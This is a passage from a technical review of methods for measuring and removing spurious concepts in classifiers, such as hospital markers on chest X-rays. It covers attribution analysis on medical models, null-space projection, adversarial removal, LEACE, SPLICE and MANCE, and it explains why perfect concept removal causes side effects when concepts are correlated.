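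Hasić and colleagues also ran CMA on a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They needed only the probabilities the model's interface returned for five answer options. The text's average share rose from 29.8% in the third of cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% in the third with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This fits the reliance on text that other researchers have found in medical models. However, the model's true reliance on each input is unknown, and cases with long descriptions may differ in other ways. Comparing the same case with its full description and a shortened one would be a better test.

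### When the shortcut is common

CMA detects shortcuts that make a prediction unusual, and the planted ones were rare. Only four examples in the X-ray reference population had the hospital marker, so the 25th most similar case to a marked film had to be an unmarked one, which put the marked film far from its neighbours. If 30 of the 100 examples had been marked, the 25th neighbour could have been marked too, and the prediction would then have looked normal. In the invented dataset from the start of this report, half the films have a marker, so CMA could easily miss the shortcut. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

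The attributions may also look normal if the shortcut is in the modality that the classifier usually relies on. In OpenI, the text already accounted for 71.7% of the average attribution without any planted shortcut, so the hospital marker was easy to notice when it raised the image's share from 18.8% to 77.7%. A telltale phrase in the reports might hardly change these shares, but Hasić and colleagues did not plant one there.

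The image swaps that Lotfinia and colleagues used on chest X-rays can detect that a model ignores images even when it ignores all of them. They revealed this in LLaVA-Med, whereas comparing the model's predictions with one another would show nothing unusual. But swaps require labelled X-rays and don't show which part of the X-ray matters.

Even a correctly detected imbalance may not be an error. Neither Parcalabescu and Frank nor Hasić and colleagues assume that a model should rely equally on both modalities. In one example from Hasić and colleagues, a classifier predicts a collapsed lung although the report rules it out, and the image's share is 86.8%. A collapse visible in the image could produce the same share. Editing the image is more informative. Removing a tube from it changes the prediction to fluid around the lungs, which suggests that the classifier relied on the tube.

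The edits may be medically implausible even when they change the prediction. Hasić and colleagues also caution that the three terms describe how the classifier responds to particular edits, not causes in the world. They also caution that their thresholds carry no guaranteed false-alarm rate, because they used the same reference cases to fit and calibrate them. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so checking all 2,182 X-rays would take 27 to 43 hours. The method is therefore better suited to occasional audits than to checking predictions as a hospital makes them.

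## How is a concept removed inside a model, and what else does the removal change?

Some concepts don't correspond to a separate part of the input that one could edit. The gender of a tweet's author, for example, may influence many small choices of wording, and nobody knows exactly which words would differ if the author were of another gender. Kumar and colleagues think that most sensitive or spurious concepts in text are like this. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a politician. The politician's name is easy to replace, but the choice of politician also affects the article's topics and adjectives, so a classifier could probably still identify the politician without the name. Language models can now write a fluent version of the article about someone else, which was too hard for them in 2020, but someone still has to decide which topics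 and adjectives should stay the same.

Researchers can instead edit the representation. The encoder processes the original input, a removal method changes the resulting vector so that a probe can no longer predict the concept from it, and the rest of the classifier computes its output from the changed vector. Researchers treat the change in output as a measure of how much the classifier relies on the concept. This measure is valid only if the method removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. The experiments in this section use models of text alone or images alone, but the same methods can be applied to the joint vector of a multimodal classifier, as a later section on memes describes.

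### Projecting out a probe's direction

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. One can picture its weights as a direction in the space of all possible vectors. Iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, deletes such directions one after another:

1. Run the encoder on examples with known concept labels and collect the vectors.
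2. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and scale its weights to a vector *w* of length 1.
3. Replace every vector *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, where *w*·*h* is the probe's weighted sum. That sum is now zero for every example, so the probe no longer works.
4. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

The null space of a probe is the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. Projecting onto this null space once often doesn't fully remove the concept, because other directions also carry information about it.

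Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They reasoned that removing a property the model uses should make its predictions worse, so a property can't matter much if removing it has little effect. They removed one property at a time from the vectors just before BERT's word-prediction layer. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

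| Property | Guessing | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
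| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundaries did not lower accuracy, so this part of BERT apparently doesn't use them. Removing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points. The last column controls for the damage that any removal does. In this case, deleting 264 random directions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, so most of the drop came from losing the part of speech. The control gives much less support to the result for grammatical relations, because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and hardly anything works after removing any 738 directions.

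Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed anything besides the property. They gave the correct property label back to the model and retrained its last layer. Word accuracy returned to 97.3% for broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information too. This check is less reliable when the concept is correlated with the task. If a hospital marker predicts illness, giving the marker back would partly make up for lost information about the illness.

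### Training an encoder to forget

Feder and colleagues deal with correlated concepts by naming them in advance. The treated concept is the one whose effect they want to measure, such as the use of adjectives. A control concept is a correlated one that the representation should keep, such as the politician in the article. They take a trained BERT model and train it further with the loss

*L* = *L*(BERT's original tasks) + *L*(control concept) − λ*L*(treated concept).

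Each concept's term comes from a small classifier attached to BERT. The classifier for the treated concept learns to detect adjectives, while the minus sign makes BERT change so that adjectives are harder to detect. Gradient reversal does both at once by multiplying the training signal by −λ as it passes from the classifier back into BERT. This is called adversarial removal because BERT and the classifier are trained toward opposite goals.

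Feder and colleagues measure the effect on a sentiment classifier by comparing its class probabilities under the original and new encoders. If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They average these effects over all test texts to get the estimate.

They report that null-space projection overestimates effects because it has no control concepts. However, their method protects only the concepts that researchers list. It also compares two encoders with different training, so the estimate includes anything else that the extra training changed. Elazar and colleagues rejected adversarial removal partly because they wanted to study BERT without such changes.

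### Why a probe picks up other features

Both approaches rely on a probe to find the concept, but the probe may be using other features. An earlier section described a lemma by Kumar and colleagues showing that a classifier can give weight to a marker it doesn't need. They prove the same lemma for probes, with task and concept reversed. Under the corresponding assumptions, a maximum-margin probe gives some weight to the task features even when the concept features alone identify the concept perfectly. This happens if the task features also predict the concept on the training points closest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe.

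This invented example uses the same group sizes as the 1,000 X-rays in the first section. The task value measures the clinical findings. The concept value is positive on films with a marker and negative on films without one, and its size measures how clearly the representation encodes the marker's presence or absence. A clean classifier uses the task value as its score and predicts "abnormal" when the score is above zero.

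| Film | Number | Task | Concept | Clean score | Score after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, marker | 450 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Normal, no marker | 450 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Abnormal, no marker | 50 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Normal, marker | 50 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1.60 |
| New film: abnormal, marker | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.32 |

A probe that uses only the concept value detects every marker, with a margin of 0.5. The slanted probe, which computes 0.6 × task + 0.8 × concept, also detects every marker, but with a margin of 1 on all 1,000 films. Maximum-margin training therefore produces the slanted probe.

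Projecting out this direction changes the task value to

task − 0.6 × (0.6 × task + 0.8 × concept) = 0.64 × task − 0.48 × concept.

The clean classifier still uses the same coordinate, but that coordinate now contains the marker, so the classifier now uses the marker, which it did not do before. Its prediction for the new film at (1, 2) changes from "abnormal" to "normal", because 0.64 − 0.96 = −0.32. Its predictions for all 1,000 original films stay correct, so accuracy on them would not reveal the damage.

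After the first projection, all the vectors lie on a single line, and a probe can still identify the marker on 900 of the 1,000 films from their position along it. A second round therefore deletes that direction too. Every vector is now (0, 0), so the classifier has no information to distinguish one film from another.

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 describes both kinds of damage in the general case. If the first probe uses concept and task features together, projection mixes them, and later rounds can't undo this. If the probe uses only task features, projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each further round that deletes a new direction shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds nothing may remain.

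### Why adversarial removal can leave the concept in

Theorem 3.3 applies to adversarial removal when the representation is frozen and training adjusts only a linear layer on top of it. Under assumptions like those of the lemma, there is a layer that keeps the concept but gives the main classifier a larger margin than the correct layer does. The adversarial probe is equally accurate on both layers, so choosing between them by probe accuracy and margin would select the layer that keeps the concept. With two further assumptions about the points nearest the boundaries, that layer also has a better combined loss.

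The four training points from the earlier section on margins show how this can happen. Their (core, concept) values were (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Suppose the new layer reduces each point to a single number. As before, the smallest margin for the main task is 1 if the layer keeps only the core value and 1.41 if it computes (core + concept)/√2. In both cases, a probe that predicts "marker" for positive numbers is right on two of the four points. In adversarial training, removing the concept would therefore reduce the main task's margin without making the probe less accurate.

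These proofs are about linear layers and maximum-margin training. CausaLM adjusts all of BERT before training on the main task begins, so Theorem 3.3 doesn't directly apply to it. Whether ordinary networks fail in the same way has to be tested by experiment.

### Removing a concept that the classifier never used

Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on four text tasks, each with a correlated concept:

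- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept;
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender;
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race;
- whether a sentence contains a number word, with the sentence's length.

The null-space projection experiments began with classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the concept. These classifiers could not have learned the correlation, so removing the concept should not change their predictions. But accuracy on the number-word task eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The contradiction classifier's accuracy also fell to chance, except when there was no correlation. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy dropped below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

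A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded from these drops that the classifiers used negation, gender, race or length. Comparing the drops with those caused by removing random directions might not prevent this mistake, because a slanted probe lines up with the task feature and a random direction rarely does.

Stopping before accuracy collapses doesn't solve the problem either. On the number-word task, Kumar and colleagues changed a sentence's length directly and observed the classifier's response. When label and concept agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round of projection. By then, changing the length changed the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, because of the same mixing as in the X-ray example.

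Adversarial removal left much of the concept in place. On the contradiction task, it reduced reliance on negation words compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the Twitter tasks, it made no significant difference. On the number-word task, where ordinary training had not produced a shortcut, adversarial removal introduced some reliance on length. It also made a clean contradiction classifier rely on negation.

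The adversarial probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of whether the removal had failed. If label and concept agree in 80% of examples, a probe can still guess the concept 80% of the time from a representation that contains only task features. An accuracy of 80% can therefore occur whether or not the concept was removed.

### Two checks on a removal method

Based on these experiments, Kumar and colleagues propose a sanity check that a removal method should not turn a clean classifier into one that uses the concept. The same check could give amnesic probing a better baseline than random directions. Researchers would build a clean classifier for the same task, remove the concept from its representation, and measure how much its output changes. Any change is collateral damage, so an effect of similar size in the classifier being studied would be poor evidence that it relies on the concept.

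Their other proposal is a spuriousness score for the classifier that results from a removal:

ψ = |1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

The minority examples are those that break the usual correlation, such as abnormal films without a marker. If the classifier gets 60% of these right and a clean one gets 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. Dividing by the clean classifier's accuracy allows for the possibility that the minority examples are harder. On the number-word task, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of actually changing the sentence length.

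The spuriousness score only measures reliance that affects accuracy. In the first section, a classifier that gave the marker a weight of 0.4 was still right on every film, so its score would be zero. But an unusually good classifier would get a positive score, because the formula uses an absolute value.

### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

Later work found slanted probes in image models too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on an image classifier's representations. They then tried to train probes without any pictures of the object. For horses, the positive examples were 50 pictures that the original probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and the negative examples were ordinary pictures without horses.

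On real examples, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the new ones 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The two probes for the same object pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Probes for sinks and toilets, which often share a room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Synthetic images that strongly activated the car probe seemed to show roads and vegetation, and these faded when the researchers subtracted the direction of the probe trained without cars.

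Projecting out such a "car" direction would therefore also remove part of the model's representation of roads. The experiment may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each probe learned from only 100 pictures, in a space with enough dimensions to separate them perfectly, so it could easily have picked up accidental cues. A picture that a probe mistakes for a horse may also contain a similar animal, whose features legitimately overlap with a horse's. Still, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that its direction represents only the intended concept. Probes did better when they used the same weights at every position in the image, or when they learned from outlines of the object.

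Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead train the directions for many concepts together. To the usual loss they add

α × ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

Each row of the matrix *C* is one concept's direction, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine similarities between all pairs of directions. The penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. In the X-ray example, the slanted probe has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the task direction, and the penalty would push it towards the concept direction (0, 1). If α is too large, the directions end up at right angles but no longer match their concepts.

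To test this, they planted a shortcut in photographs of faces by adding a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the two marks were correlated. An image classifier trained on these pictures to recognise blond hair did poorly when every test picture had a timestamp.

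Removing the ordinary timestamp direction helped slightly on those pictures but greatly reduced accuracy on pictures without any marks. Removing the orthogonal direction instead let the classifier do well on both. This may be because, in heatmaps, the ordinary direction responded to the box as well as the timestamp, while the orthogonal one responded mainly to the timestamp.

The method needs labels for every concept it is supposed to protect. In this experiment, the labelled concepts included blond hair, so the penalty kept the timestamp direction away from the feature the classifier needed. The timestamp and the box were also artificial marks, unrelated to each other. Forcing concept directions to be at right angles makes less sense for concepts that overlap, such as lipstick and heavy makeup.

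### An exact guarantee against linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid training a probe. They prove that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. A linear probe's average loss on the examples that share a concept value can't be lower than its loss on their average vector, so if every such group has the same average, the probe can't do better than a constant guess.

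The remaining task is to make the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with a formula:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ).

The formula subtracts the overall average μ from the original vector and applies *W*, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. *P* then picks out the part correlated with the concept, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one has the smallest mean squared change.

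Belrose and colleagues present LEACE as a remedy for the unintended damage that Kumar and colleagues found. When they repeated the amnesic probing of parts of speech in BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while null-space projection deleted 360 in 20 rounds and still left a probe able to predict parts of speech better than chance. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where the removal affects word prediction. Projection had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

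They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger language models. For the smallest LLaMA model, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which also blocks linear probes but ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24, making the concept's measured effect about two and a half times as large as with LEACE.

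A smaller edit is not necessarily a clean one, however. In the X-ray example, the average vector is (0.8, 0.65) for films with a marker and (−0.8, −0.65) for films without. Most of the marked films are abnormal, so part of this difference comes from illness. For these 1,000 films, the formula subtracts (0.8, 0.65) from every marked film and adds it to every unmarked one. The clean classifier's score becomes

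0.52 × task − 0.64 × concept.

This gives the marker more weight than the slanted projection did, and the new film's score drops to −0.76. LEACE's guarantee still holds, since both groups now have an average of zero, but a classifier that did not use the marker before now does.

### Why the correlation forces a side effect

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable for any method that makes the averages equal. Suppose a linear score averages *g*₁ on abnormal films and *g*₀ on normal ones, with or without a marker. In the invented data, 90% of marked films and 10% of unmarked films are abnormal, so the score's average differs between marked and unmarked films by

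(0.9 − 0.1) × (*g*₁ − *g*₀).

Equal averages require this difference to be zero, so *g*₁ = *g*₀ and the score does not detect illness. A linear score that still detects illness must therefore have different averages for marked and unmarked films with the same diagnosis, or change with illness by different amounts in the two groups. After LEACE, the classifier's score is 0.2 on marked abnormal films and 1.8 on unmarked ones.

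He and colleagues found this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They removed the tube concept from the vectors of an X-ray encoder and then trained new classifiers on the edited vectors. They also tested task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the averages only among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The figures are AUC values, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

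| | No removal | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, better of two probes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in patients with a tube. Its AUC for telling films with both from films with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the AUC fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The removal had made the tube count as evidence against the diagnosis, as in the invented example.

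The task-conditional version avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and hid the tube about equally well within each diagnosis. In the invented example, marked and unmarked films with the same diagnosis differ only in their concept value, so this version does not change the clean classifier's score, and it would pass Kumar and colleagues' sanity check. However, the tube remains partly predictable overall, because the diagnosis predicts it.

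This advantage depends on a strong correlation. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The method also needs enough examples of every combination of the two concepts. Only about 100 films with a tube but no collapsed lung were available to fit each removal, and this was the group in which the linear probe did better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE.

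Subtracting a concept's average effect from each example can be worse than not removing the concept. Researchers had proposed this method to protect patients' privacy, and Kim and colleagues used a similar subtraction in the X-ray study described in the first section. A study by He and colleagues found that it made the tube easier for a small neural network to detect among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with no removal. The average is partly an effect of the diagnosis, so subtracting it leaves a new trace of the tube.

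### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can still detect a concept when both groups have the same average. Suppose a representation encodes every unmarked film as 0 and the marked films as −1 or 1, equally often. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but a network that computes the absolute value can identify every marked film. On the photographs of faces, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images after LEACE, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks had 0.86 to 0.90.

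After a concept is removed linearly, later nonlinear layers may still be able to use it, so an unchanged output wouldn't show that the original network ignored the concept. This problem doesn't arise when only a linear layer follows the removal. Retraining can also reverse part of the removal's effect. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the changed vectors, the difference rose to 0.158.

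Earlier nonlinear methods blocked one family of nonlinear probes, but probes from other families could still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block all nonlinear probes without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Newer methods, such as Obliviator (2025), are nevertheless designed to make the representation statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe could do better than guessing.

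He and colleagues prove that even removing the marker completely would have the side effect. Their argument for averages also works for the full distribution of scores. Suppose the marker is correlated with illness and the representation is independent of the marker. Then any score that still detects illness must be distributed differently on marked and unmarked films with the same diagnosis. A clean classifier whose scores depend only on the diagnosis doesn't show this difference, so perfect removal would have to change its output.

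## What does the measured effect mean when other features still reveal the concept?

In an earlier example, erasing a hospital marker from an X-ray had no effect on a classifier that used it, because a phrase in the report identified the same hospital. This makes the marker a recoverable concept, meaning the remaining features still reveal it. Better editing tools can't solve this problem, since even a perfect edit would give the same result.

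### Two cues for one hospital

Let A be 1 if the film has a marker and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the text names the hospital that uses these markers and 0 otherwise. A redundant classifier gives "abnormal" the probability

σ(3 · max(A, B) − 1.5),

where max(A, B) is the larger of the two values and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Either cue is enough to raise the output, and the second adds nothing. For comparison, an additive classifier outputs σ(1.5A + 1.5B − 1.5). The table gives both outputs for an invented set of 1,000 films in which the cues agree 95% of the time.

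| Marker | Hospital name | Films | Redundant classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 475 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 475 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On a film with both cues, removing either one leaves the redundant classifier's output at 0.82, but removing both lowers it to 0.18. Each single effect is therefore zero, even though the joint effect is 0.64. With the additive classifier, removing either cue lowers the output by 0.32, so a single removal is enough to show that the classifier relies on that cue.

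Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time makes it seem that neither broke it. Mueller argues that the same can happen in neural networks, for instance when two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum. But he says that causes in a network usually add up, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

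Exact zeros may therefore be rare, but the measured effect of removing one cue can still be too small. If the score is 3A + 3B − 1.5, the probability is 0.99 with both cues, 0.82 with one and 0.18 with neither. Removing either cue alone lowers the probability by only 0.17, although removing both lowers it by 0.81. Measuring changes in the score instead of the probability would fix this, but would not help with the redundant classifier.

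The measured effect also depends on the direction of the edit. Erasing the marker from the 500 marked films changes the redundant classifier's output on only the 25 whose text doesn't name the hospital. The average effect is 0.03, so a researcher who only erased markers would find almost no effect. Adding a marker to the 500 unmarked films changes the output on 475 of them, for an average effect of 0.60. The causal concept effect, which averages over all 1,000 films, is 0.32. Reber and colleagues warn that the effects on inputs with and without the attribute can differ substantially, and they advise researchers to choose the one that fits their question.

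Mueller recommends testing in both directions. A classifier that needs both cues, such as σ(3 · min(A, B) − 1.5), has the opposite problem. Erasing the marker from a film with both cues lowers the classifier's output from 0.82 to 0.18, but adding a marker to a film with neither cue leaves the output unchanged.

### Fixed, total and cluster effects

So far the edits have held every other feature fixed, but a concept can affect other features. Suppose the radiologist's report mentions the marker whenever there is one, and let C be 1 if it does. An additive classifier now outputs σ(A + B + C − 1.5), which is 0.82 when all three cues are present.

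| What the edit removes | Output | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker (fixed effect) | 0.62 | 0.20 | Would cropping out the marker change the prediction? |
| Marker and the report's mention of it (total effect) | 0.38 | 0.44 | Would the prediction change if the hospital stopped using markers? |
| Marker, mention and hospital name (cluster effect) | 0.18 | 0.64 | How much does the prediction depend on signs of the hospital? |

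The fixed effect measures reliance on the marker itself. A total effect requires a causal model of which features follow from the concept. Here the mention follows from the marker, but the hospital's name would be in the text even without the marker. For a cluster effect, someone has to decide which features belong to the cluster. If the classifier were σ(3 · max(A, B, C) − 1.5), the fixed and total effects would be zero, but the cluster effect would still be 0.64.

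The natural effect, as defined in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024), resembles the total effect but can also include the effects of correlated features that the property being studied didn't cause. The paper examines how properties of a text affect its readers. For the isolated effect, it compares texts with and without a property while giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups. For the natural effect, it lets the rest vary as it usually does. If texts with factual errors also contain more inflammatory language, the natural effect of the errors includes part of the effect of that language, even if the errors didn't cause it.

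The raw difference and the adjusted effect can even have opposite signs. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, analysed consumer complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 20 points. If the adjustment is adequate, both numbers are right, because the first compares polite complaints, as people write them, with the rest, while the second estimates the effect of politeness itself.

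### What a perfect removal takes with it

Redundant features cause a different problem when researchers remove a concept from a representation and use a probe to check the result. If a method deletes the marker perfectly but leaves the hospital name, a probe can still use the name to predict the marker correctly on 950 of the 1,000 films. An accuracy of 95% therefore doesn't show whether the removal worked, an ambiguity that Kumar and colleagues pointed out.

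Reducing the probe's accuracy to chance (50%) requires damaging the hospital name too. That is sometimes acceptable, but the name may be legitimate evidence. For example, if the hospital treats only serious lung disease, a doctor would reasonably take the name into account.

After the marker is perfectly removed, no classifier can detect the name correctly on more than 55% of films. Half the films have a marker, so any prediction independent of the marker matches it on half of the films. Such a prediction can match the name only on those films and on the 5% where marker and name differ.

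*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general bound for a representation X that takes finitely many values and fully reveals the concept A. Perfectly removing A can preserve at most H(X | A) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If X consists of the marker and the name, it starts with 1.29 bits, and at most 0.29 can survive. One edit reaches this limit by storing only whether the two cues agree, but its output can't be used to tell whether the text named the hospital.

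Blocking only linear probes is less demanding and leaves a choice about what else to preserve. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom in a method called SPLICE. Like LEACE, it makes the average vector the same for every value of the concept, but it also leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Among the linear edits that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the vectors least.

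Holsteg and colleagues tested SPLICE on biographies and toxic comments, using test sets in which the task and the concept were uncorrelated. The more strongly the two were correlated in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy. This advantage depends on refitting the classifier with a penalty on large weights, as they did. They prove that a linear classifier refitted without the penalty makes identical predictions whether SPLICE or LEACE removed the concept.

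SPLICE also doesn't solve the problem with clean classifiers from the previous section. In the example with one task value and one concept value, it would turn the clean classifier's score into

1.44 × task − 1.78 × concept.

Apart from rounding, this is the score after LEACE multiplied by 2.78, so the classifier would make the same mistakes after either method.

Preserving a covariance doesn't necessarily preserve a model's behaviour either. Holsteg and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In the original model, a one-unit increase in a factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. The increase after SPLICE might be welcome when repairing a model, but it is a side effect when measuring the effect of stereotypes.

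### When two concepts almost never occur apart

The 55% limit comes from how rarely the marker and the name disagree. The same rarity makes it hard to estimate their separate effects from existing data. Such estimates assume overlap, which means that for any values of the other features, the concept is sometimes present and sometimes absent:

0 < P(A = 1 | other features) < 1.

In the invented data, only 50 of the 1,000 films have one cue without the other. A common estimation method weights each film by 1 divided by the probability of its marker value given its other features. A film whose marker and name disagree gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, while a film whose cues agree gets about 1.05. If the cues agreed 99.9% of the time, the estimate would depend heavily on the single exception, which would have a weight of 1,000. If they always agreed, we couldn't separate their effects using the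 data.

Gui and Veitch call the violation of overlap in text only apparent, because an estimate doesn't have to adjust for the whole text. Overlap seems to fail because a complaint's wording determines whether it is polite, so two complaints with the same wording can't differ in politeness. They divide the text into parts that depend only on the attribute, only on other properties, or on both. In an album review, "terrible" might depend only on the sentiment, "two discs" only on the product, and "the bass sounds muddy" on both. The adjustment can leave out the words that depend only on the sentiment.

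Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent. They then adjust for these two predictions instead of the text itself. This discards details that reveal the attribute but have no other bearing on the outcome, and nobody has to mark those details by hand.

They tested the method on 10,685 music reviews and simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true effect of a positive review. The method's average error was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that uses only the predicted outcomes. The full method did better in seven of eight settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, but the simpler method's almost never did.

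The method still needs overlap in the parts that remain. If a marker always came with the hospital's name, and the name separately affected the outcome, overlap would fail whichever summary was used. The two predicted outcomes can help reveal this problem. If they are accurate and predict the attribute almost perfectly, the data can't support a reliable estimate.

Lin and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Describing the rest of the text in more detail leaves out fewer features that affect the outcome, but it also predicts the attribute better, which weakens overlap. In reviews with a simulated outcome, they used two to nine word categories to describe the rest of the text. The estimates came closer to the true effect as the number of categories grew, even though overlap worsened. The balance could differ in other data, especially with language-model vectors with hundreds of numbers.

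Measuring a trained classifier's reliance doesn't require overlap, since one can run the classifier on combinations that never occur in the data. But the result may not hold for another copy of the classifier trained on the same data. If marker and name always coincided in training, the redundant and additive classifiers would give the same output for every training film, but on a film with only a marker, the redundant classifier would output 0.82 and the additive one 0.50.

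Removing a concept from a representation is even harder. If the marker and the name always occur together, a probe trained on their labels can't distinguish the marker's direction from the name's. The edited vectors may also be unlike anything the classifier would compute from a real input, which makes its response to them hard to interpret.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to keep edits realistic. For each vector, their method finds the most similar vectors from natural inputs and the main directions in which they vary. It then uses a nonlinear probe to determine how to change the vector to hide the concept, but applies only the part of that change that lies along those directions. The method also limits the size of each step and periodically retrains the probe to find any remaining traces of the concept.

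Their strongest version begins with LEACE and a second linear edit. Across 39 combinations of language models and concepts, a new probe then beat always guessing the more common value by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. For a version without the restriction on directions, the margin was 6 to 10 points. These averages include only cases where the method kept damage to another labelled concept within a set limit, which the unrestricted version exceeded more often.

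Correlated concepts remained much harder to separate. Avitan and colleagues also removed each of 40 attributes from representations of face photographs, allowing other attributes to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on average. The strongest version of the method stayed within this limit for 39 of the 40 attributes when they measured the loss on the five attributes least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they measured it on the five most correlated. For the target "male", for example, the most correlated attribute is lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

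### Checks that narrow the interpretation

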